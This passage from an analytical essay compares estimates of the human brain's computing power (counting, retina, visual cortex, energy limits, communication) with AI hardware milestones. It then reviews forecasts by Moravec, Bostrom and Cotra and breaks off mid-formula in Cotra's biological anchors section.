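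Kurzweil gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation that also captures the important nonlinear behaviour of each neuron and connection. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal. This uses the same 100 Hz firing rate that made Bostrom's estimate too high. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the total falls to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, close to the figure for the simpler simulation.

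Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing it with language software. A speech recogniser that roughly matched people needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler judged that the task occupies more than 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need less than 10¹² FLOP/s. Machine translation at one sentence a second took 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which he equated with 1% of the brain, giving 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. According to AI Impacts, Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

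Carlsmith compared the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. The network uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To complete the estimate, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of recognition. He also had to guess how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since it does worse on unfamiliar pictures and recognises fewer categories.

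In the middle case, the network has to be 100 times larger, which raises the requirement to 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task takes up 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has about 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give totals from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith admits that the largest growth factor, 1,000, is arbitrary, and doubts that the question about shares has an answer, since the network and the cortex may do work too different to compare. But the comparison has some basis. Networks trained to classify pictures develop detectors for edges and curves like those in the visual cortex, and they are among the best predictors of how its neurons fire. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s requires assuming that the network does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary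 visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the range from counting is not far too low.

### Whether one piece can represent the whole

All of these estimates assume that a gram, neuron or synapse takes about as much computing to reproduce in one part of the brain as in another. The retina is unusual because it has to fit inside the eye and let light through, its signals run mostly in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience than the cortex does. If learning takes a lot of computing to reproduce, scaling up from the retina gives too low a figure. Moravec argued that it gives too high a figure, because evolution has probably perfected the retina more than most nerve tissue, so that it does more computing for its size. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly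 simple, and that it probably has about a hundred types of cell.

It is hard even to say what job a region of the cortex does. In mice, running and other movements predict activity in the primary visual cortex. When researchers recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. A classifier that did all the image processing would therefore still not do everything the region does.

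If any region could represent the whole brain, different regions should give similar totals. The estimates from speech, translation, hearing and Moravec's retina comparison agree to some extent, since all fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁵. But researchers could make these comparisons only for tasks that machines already performed well, and none involves long-term planning or learning a new trade. The tasks they compared may be the ones that need the least computing. If so, the estimates are too low, and averaging more of them would not correct the error.

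### The energy limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer needs to erase information. A memory cell may hold either 0 or 1 before it is erased, and it holds a known value afterwards. Halving the number of possible states lowers the cell's entropy (a measure of how many arrangements a physical system can have) by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. This requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them, where T is their absolute temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result, now called Landauer's principle, in 1961, and *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) reports that experimenters confirmed it in 2012.

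The brain runs at about 310 kelvin on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

- 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased
- 20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

This is generous, because much of the energy is used to keep cells alive. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.66 watts available for electrical spiking in the cortex and gets 1.2 × 10²¹.

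Converting bit erasures to FLOP requires assuming that every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. If both assumptions hold, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. The limit is lower if the brain works like a digital computer. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Present multiplier circuits erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers it to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

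The laws of physics do not require the first assumption to hold. A step that a machine can undo loses no information, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives swapping two bits as an example of such a step. Multiplication also becomes reversible if the machine keeps one of the original numbers. In theory, a machine can carry out any computation reversibly, with only a modest increase in time and memory. A brain that did so could perform far more computation than we would estimate from the number of bits it erases.

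Real neurons show little sign of working near the minimum energy. According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons*, a single spike uses enough energy for about 7.8 billion bit erasures at that minimum. Some processes in cells do come close to the limit. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* that the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the minimum. But signalling between neurons relies on large, warm, noisy parts that have to amplify their signals to make them detectable above the noise.

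Carlsmith found arguments about the brain's biological machinery more persuasive than Landauer's principle itself. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, which releases about 25 kT of energy, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules a second. If each useful operation takes at least one molecule, about 10²⁰ FLOP/s should be enough to match the brain. Paul Christiano was very confident that it would take at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. These limits depend on a judgement about how neurons work, not on physics alone.

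### Estimates from communication

Brains and computers both have to move information as well as transform it, and a processor is useless while it waits for data. So the communication method uses the speed at which the brain moves information as a clue to how much it computes.

AI Impacts measures this speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit computer engineers use to test how fast a machine can explore a large random network of points (vertices) and links (edges). AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversal. This gives the brain 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, which AI Impacts did not investigate, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

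Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single V100 GPU. He estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 moves ten times the first amount to and from its own memory and 300 times the second to other chips. If the brain's computing is in the same proportion to the data it moves, it should need no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

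Applying the same reasoning to memory gives a much higher estimate. At one byte per synapse, matching the brain's storage would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The brain is therefore equivalent to less than one V100 or to thousands, depending on which feature is matched. Brains and graphics processors have different proportions of memory, communication and arithmetic, so a brain's capacity for one of these cannot be inferred from its capacity for another.

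### Comparing the methods

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | What the answer depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Counting neurons and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Operations per signal |
| Retina, Moravec's detections | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | How to scale up from retina to brain |
| Retina, neural network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Whether the networks are larger than necessary |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Two guessed factors |
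| Energy limit | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | Bits erased per useful step |
| Communication, TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Whether brains share the supercomputers' ratio |
| Communication, V100 | At most 10¹⁴ | Which features of the chip to compare |

Carlsmith gave most weight to counting, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Carlsmith also estimated the minimum computing power needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. That minimum was given a 15% chance of being below 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% of being between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, 30% between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, 20% between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹, and 5% above 10²¹.

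Several of the ranges in the table overlap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, but this agreement would be strong evidence only if the methods' errors were independent, and some are not. The TEPS estimate and the counting method both start with the number of spikes arriving at synapses. The counting method multiplies it by 1 to 100 FLOP, and the TEPS estimate by about 500. If neuroscientists have the firing rate wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The visual cortex estimate does not use firing rates, but its guessed factors are uncertain enough to produce almost any plausible total. A researcher who expected an answer near 10¹⁵ would probably question a guess that led to 10²¹ but accept one that led to 10¹⁶.

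Expert opinion has the same weakness. Carlsmith had the impression that specialists who favour simple models do so for synapses, dendrites and learning alike. If they are wrong about one, they are probably wrong about the others, so their errors will add up instead of cancelling.

The energy limit is the most independent of the methods because it doesn't require a firing rate or a decision about which parts of a neuron matter. However, it supports a much weaker conclusion, since it counts against requirements above about 10²¹ FLOP/s but can't be used to choose between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹.

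Newer papers add less evidence than their number suggests, because many reuse an existing figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second to compare the brain with physical limits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also adopts 10¹⁶, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and calls it "a deliberately rough yardstick". Different assumptions can produce very different estimates. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it assumes the brain holds 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes of information, thousands of times more than one byte per synapse would give. AI Impacts found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

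10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a reasonable central guess, but the seven lines of evidence for it amount to perhaps two or three separate ones, and an error of a factor of 100 in either direction would not be surprising. A working machine would be better evidence than any of these calculations. A program that matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would prove that this much computing power is enough. If programs on such hardware fall short, the result is harder to interpret, because either the computing power or the program could be inadequate.

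## What AI could do as hardware passed the estimates

If human-level AI follows once machines reach the brain's capacity, the years when they reached it should stand out in the history of AI. Four estimates from the last two sections serve as markers of that capacity. Moravec's figure was 10¹⁴ operations per second, Carlsmith's central guess was 10¹⁵, and counting neurons and synapses gave a range that went up to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks need more than 10²¹.

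### Machines against the estimates

| Machine | Date | Operations per second | Number format | Highest marker reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L, IBM supercomputer | 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 64-bit | 10¹⁴ |
| V100, Nvidia chip, about $10,000 | 2017 | About 10¹⁴ | 16-bit | 10¹⁴ |
| Fugaku, Japanese supercomputer | 2020 | About 4 × 10¹⁷ | 64-bit | 10¹⁷ |
| B200, Nvidia chip | 2025 | About 5 × 10¹⁵ | 8-bit | 10¹⁵ |
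| All AI chips in operation | End of 2025 | About 3 × 10²² | 8-bit | 10²¹ |
| Colossus 2, data centre in Tennessee | November 2026 | About 3 × 10²¹ | 8-bit | 10²¹ |

The last three rows are conversions. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. This unit compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running.

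The rows in the table are not directly comparable because they use different number formats. A 64-bit number has about 16 decimal digits of precision, which scientists want for simulating weather or explosions, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak rate, so the newer machines look better in the table than they would at a common precision. At 16 bits, Colossus 2 would still perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. Low precision is also less of a handicap here than it sounds, because the strength of a synapse seems to carry only about 5 bits, although detailed equations for ion channels would need more.

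The figures for chips and data centres are also peak rates, which real programs rarely reach, while those for the two supercomputers are measured speeds. The Colossus 2 figure is also an outside estimate. Cottier and Bye's comparison, published two weeks before the latest update, implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Either number puts the site above 10²¹, which takes about 500,000 H100-equivalents. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Anthropic, seems to have been the first data centre to reach that level, in March 2026, when Epoch AI put it at 690,000.

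So premise 3, that hardware is reaching or has passed the brain's capacity, is true of running compute on nearly every estimate Carlsmith took seriously. Colossus 2 has the computing power of three million brains if a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and of three brains if the figure is 10²¹.

AI did not reach human level when supercomputers first passed estimates of the brain's computing power. In 2005, the year of the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, AI's best-known success was a driverless car that completed a 132-mile course in the Mojave Desert. By 2017, programs could beat the world's best Go players but could not hold a sensible conversation for long. In 2020, the year of the Fugaku supercomputer, the language model GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs that contained elementary mistakes.

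### Memory, bandwidth and power

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers reach a processor from memory, has improved far more slowly than arithmetic speed. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that peak arithmetic speed grew about threefold every two years over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew about 1.6-fold. Those rates compound to about 59,000-fold growth in arithmetic speed and 110-fold growth in bandwidth.

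To produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a chip running a standard language model reads every one of the model's weights from memory and does about two operations with each. If each weight takes one byte, that is two operations per byte, but an H100 can perform about 600 in the time it takes to read one byte. Serving a single user would therefore leave more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Operators reduce this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight is read once and used for all of them.

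Machines also matched the brain's memory capacity later than its computing speed. A single H100 exceeds 10¹⁵ operations per second but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one byte per synapse would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them. Even 12,500 H100s would amount to less than 1% of Colossus 2.

The bandwidth gap may also be narrowing, at least for running models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Chip designers can evidently put more of their effort into whatever limits performance.

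The brain is still clearly more energy-efficient than AI hardware, though how much more depends on which estimate of its computing power is right. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, enough to run 47 million brains at 20 watts each. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the site matches the computing power of only about three million brains, which makes it roughly 16 times less efficient. It is about 1,600 times less efficient if the figure is 10¹⁷, and about 1.6 times if it is 10¹⁴. Lower efficiency doesn't stop anyone from building such machines, but it affects what a human-level system would cost to run.

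### Why AI stalled before 1990

In 1998, Moravec argued that half a century of AI research had produced so little because AI programs had not benefited from the growth of computing for thirty of those years. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second).

The few AI laboratories of the 1950s used the largest computers of the day. As funding shrank and research groups multiplied, they used improvements in technology to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A 1 MIPS computer cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, as a Vax, $10,000 a few years later, as a workstation, and $1,000 by 1990, as a personal computer. After that, prices had little further to fall, and the power of their computers began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

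Moravec thought that AI's abilities had grown with computing power. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, as guided bombs did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years.

His best evidence was chess. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they gave chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the period when other AI researchers had only 1 MIPS. Chess programs improved steadily from beginners' level in the 1950s to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, without a thirty-year pause. This is close to a natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because chess benefits unusually from raw speed. A program can play better by looking at more moves, without knowing much about the world.

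In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) noted that many AI researchers had avoided the fields in Moravec's argument, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would do little for those problems, and progress in chess would not predict progress on them.

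Hanson also asked whose computer AI progress was supposed to depend on. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that no one in the field had used a fast one, and Hanson thought some had.

Moravec answered the second question from his own experience. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but communication delays between the processors limited it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He was less convincing about knowledge. He said that researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought, and that most human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether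 the accumulation of knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second, but he thought computing power was the main limit on progress at the time.

He then tried a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have to wait until year 20 for that much computing power. If funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on their computers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials were needed and how that number depended on researchers and machines. Without this, the model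 predicts only when the hardware will be ready, not when AI will arrive.

Each of them turned out to be partly right. Knowledge was a limit, and programmers never managed to type in enough of it by hand. Computing power removed much of that limit when it was used to train networks on enormous quantities of text. But the text had to exist in digital form first, and Moravec's hardware curve did not include it. The industry has also moved towards the arrangement that Hanson proposed as a challenge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would have looked extravagant to Moravec, who expected nobody to tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer on imitating one person and thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines.

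### What AI can do in December 2026

The most informative measurements come from tasks on which people have also been timed. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

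A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half the tasks of that length, and a real job also includes unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds, so the horizon does not mean that the model can replace an employee for three or four working days. Still, it is hard to describe such a system as merely retrieving what it has read.

Mathematics provides an even clearer case. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove it. Moravec's example from 1996 was an obscure conjecture that one program could attack by brute search, so AI has become much better in thirty years at the kind of task he cited.

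Broader measures have also risen quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a scale where GPT-5 is at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130. The scale has no human reference point, so it is better for measuring progress than distance from AGI.

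Robots are further behind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this is a narrow job in a controlled place. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

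Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning requires grading a great many attempts. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this easily, but there is no easy way to grade a million business strategies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability. The best fit was a separate trend, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics.

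The fourth measure, based on a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, but adds that the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, too little to detect a change reliably.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results complicate this a little, since models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap can still grow if models improve faster on verifiable tasks, but improvement is also harder to see where scoring is difficult. AI's performance on open-ended work is therefore less certain than its performance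 at proving theorems, and could be better or worse than it appears.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They argue largely that AI should be judged by the same standards as people, who are considered generally intelligent even if they make errors, lack expertise in some fields, learn slowly or cannot move. On their account, general intelligence means having enough breadth and depth, and language models have more breadth than any individual. Results in the ten months after the comment appeared in February have strengthened its case on depth.

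The opposing case starts from the gaps in ability that an average score can hide. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI on ten broad, equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%. It did well on knowledge and mathematics but got zero for storing new long-term memories. That score is more than a year old, and newer models would surely do better. The method remains useful because a superhuman score in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. Unlike a person, who gets better at a job over months, a model with fixed weights starts each task with only what it learned in training and any notes that it or its users have kept.

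The two sides disagree less about what the machines can do than about which comparison to make. The best models easily beat one ordinary adult tested at a desk on questions with definite answers. It is unproven that they can match the whole range of things that people between them do with their minds, including running a project for a year. AGI, in the sense of AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, requires this broader comparison. The evidence at the end of 2026 falls short of that standard, mostly because of open-ended work and learning over long periods, but also because of robot control if that counts as a cognitive task. The gap is small enough that a reasonable person could set "nearly all" a little lower and reach the opposite answer.

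### Why ability came later than hardware

One reason for the delay is that crossing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a machine enough running compute and says nothing about training compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by the usual outside estimate. A computer at exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need more than 600 years for that:

- 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds
- 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 630 years

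Even at full speed throughout, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 2,300 years to train GPT-4, and Fugaku about a year and a half. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents can now do dozens of training runs of that size at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. So nobody could have made GPT-4 with the same methods in 2005, although the hardware had already passed Moravec's figure. On this account, the hardware argument compared machines with the wrong quantity.

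New methods are another reason. Today's language models use the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of graphics chips. Reasoning models followed in 2024. Epoch AI points out that several changes came within months of each other, including more computing when answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so even this recent, well-measured jump has no single cause.

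The human writing that models learn from may matter most for the argument from the brain. A child does not start with a written record of what billions of adults have thought, and the estimates of neurons and synapses don't account for one. Moravec's own forecast shows the difference this record made. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He was right that computers would master theorem proving before manual skill. But because people have written down a great deal of conversation and almost nothing about how to move their fingers, computers have largely mastered conversation too, decades ahead of his schedule, while robots still struggle with household tasks.

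The record does support the weaker claim that computing power was necessary for most of this. AI stagnated where computing power was scarce, advanced in chess, where it was plentiful, and has advanced almost everywhere since it became plentiful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while language models went from curiosities to doing useful work. But investment, data and the number of researchers grew in the same years, so the parallel rise in computing power and ability doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hardware. Hanson found this gap in Moravec's model, and it remains.

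### Whether a threshold can fail

Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, which makes the hardware argument very easy to maintain. The commentary that Hanson contributed to offers an early example, from 1998. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, calculated that anyone could match Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS affordably with reprogrammable chips, and concluded that the hardware for human-level AI might already exist, leaving "a small matter of programming". In the same commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. If human-level AI had failed to appear by 2005, a believer could have moved from Clemmensen's number to Moravec's, then to Sandberg's, then to 10¹⁷ and 10²¹, citing a respectable source each time.

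The apparent delay depends just as much on the choice of estimate. The world has waited 21 years for AGI if the count starts with Blue Gene/L and 10¹⁴, but nine months if it starts with the first data centre to reach 10²¹. Someone could therefore cite the nine months to argue that AI follows hardware closely, or the 21 years to argue that hardware explains nothing.

The claim is testable only if it specifies in advance a level of computing power, a type of machine and a maximum delay. Some versions are then false. For example, the prediction that human-level AI would come within ten years of the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second failed in 2015, ten years after Blue Gene/L passed that level. A defender could fairly object that Blue Gene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory and that AI researchers never had access to it. If the ten years start instead with the V100,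 which any laboratory could buy, they end in 2027.

Moravec did better than most, and his hardware forecast has held up well. He predicted that home computers would have 100 million MIPS before 2030, and the V100 reached that speed in 2017, at about ten times the price he had in mind. He expected AI to match human abilities by roughly the middle of the century. That forecast is still open, but it looks more plausible now than when he made it.

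Defenders of the argument can't keep raising the threshold for much longer. A single site has passed 10²¹ operations per second, and Epoch AI expects one with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or more than 7 × 10²¹ operations per second, at the start of 2028. If AI still falls short of people some years after that, a lack of computing power to run it will be a poor explanation. The remaining explanations would be too little computing power for training or a missing idea, and evidence about the brain's speed is of little help in judging either.

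## Forecasts that turned brain capacity into dates

A forecaster can turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date by dividing the remaining gap by the rate at which computers improve. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that uses Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, put personal computers in 1999 at about a millionth of the human brain's power. A millionfold gain takes about twenty doublings. The computing power available for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Twenty doublings from 1999 therefore end in 2019, 2029 or 2039, depending on which rate continues. The essay estimated that closing the gap would take two or three decades.

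Moravec had made a similar prediction in 1998, that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Bostrom predicted the same year that computers would reach his lower bound of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and his upper bound of 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers reached both levels on time. Blue Gene/L passed the lower bound in 2005, and Fugaku was above the upper bound in 2020.

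These were dates for hardware, not for AI, although readers have often confused the two.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) is often cited as a failed forecast, but people disagree about what it predicted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict human-level AI around 2010. Other writers say the book's date was 2028.

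In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano quotes the sentence that seems to be the source of the earlier date. Moravec, who then thought a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations per second, wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The year 2028 comes from a heading in the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book for something more exact and found a forecast that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power within 40 years. He also found a passage that seemed to say machines would surpass people in every important way within 50.

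Moravec predicted a supercomputer with the capacity of a human brain by 2010, and Yudkowsky was wrong to present that as Moravec's date for AI. Moravec's book better supports a date for AI of 2028, or some year up to 2038, though Christiano read it as a loose forecast of 2010 to 2030.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his expectations had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
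|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort weapons laboratories make | In about 20 years |
| 1988 book | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 book | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date moved by more than forty years mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to fund first an Apollo programme for AI and then AI supercomputers, which left only cheap computers. The hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's power mattered less. The supercomputer came early, but AI researchers didn't get to use it. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

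### Cotra's move to training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model". TAI stands for transformative AI, and a model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI, although Cotra thought such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

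The compute to run a system is useless until someone has produced the system, which developers now do by training. Cotra therefore used training compute instead.

The report first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. It then projected when a developer could afford that much, as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms reduced the compute needed. For the first estimate, Cotra used several biological anchors, each a different estimate of how much computing went into "training" the human brain.

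The simplest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. With Carlsmith's central estimate and 30 years of life, the calculation is:

- 30 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds
- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

AI developers passed this total years ago. Epoch AI, in a guide to Cotra's report, puts the training of Google's 2022 language model PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the equivalent of twenty lifetimes. It was not AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of those years.

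Cotra had expected that. The report's lifetime anchor starts at about 10²⁷ FLOP and rises to about 10²⁸ after adjustments. Cotra raised it partly because engineered devices are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used enough computing to be transformative. Colossus 2 could now perform 10²⁸ operations in about 40 days at its peak 8-bit rate, or in a little over three months at 40% of that rate.

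### Horizon lengths and the other anchors

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. They start from a network about as powerful as the brain and estimate how much training it would need:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

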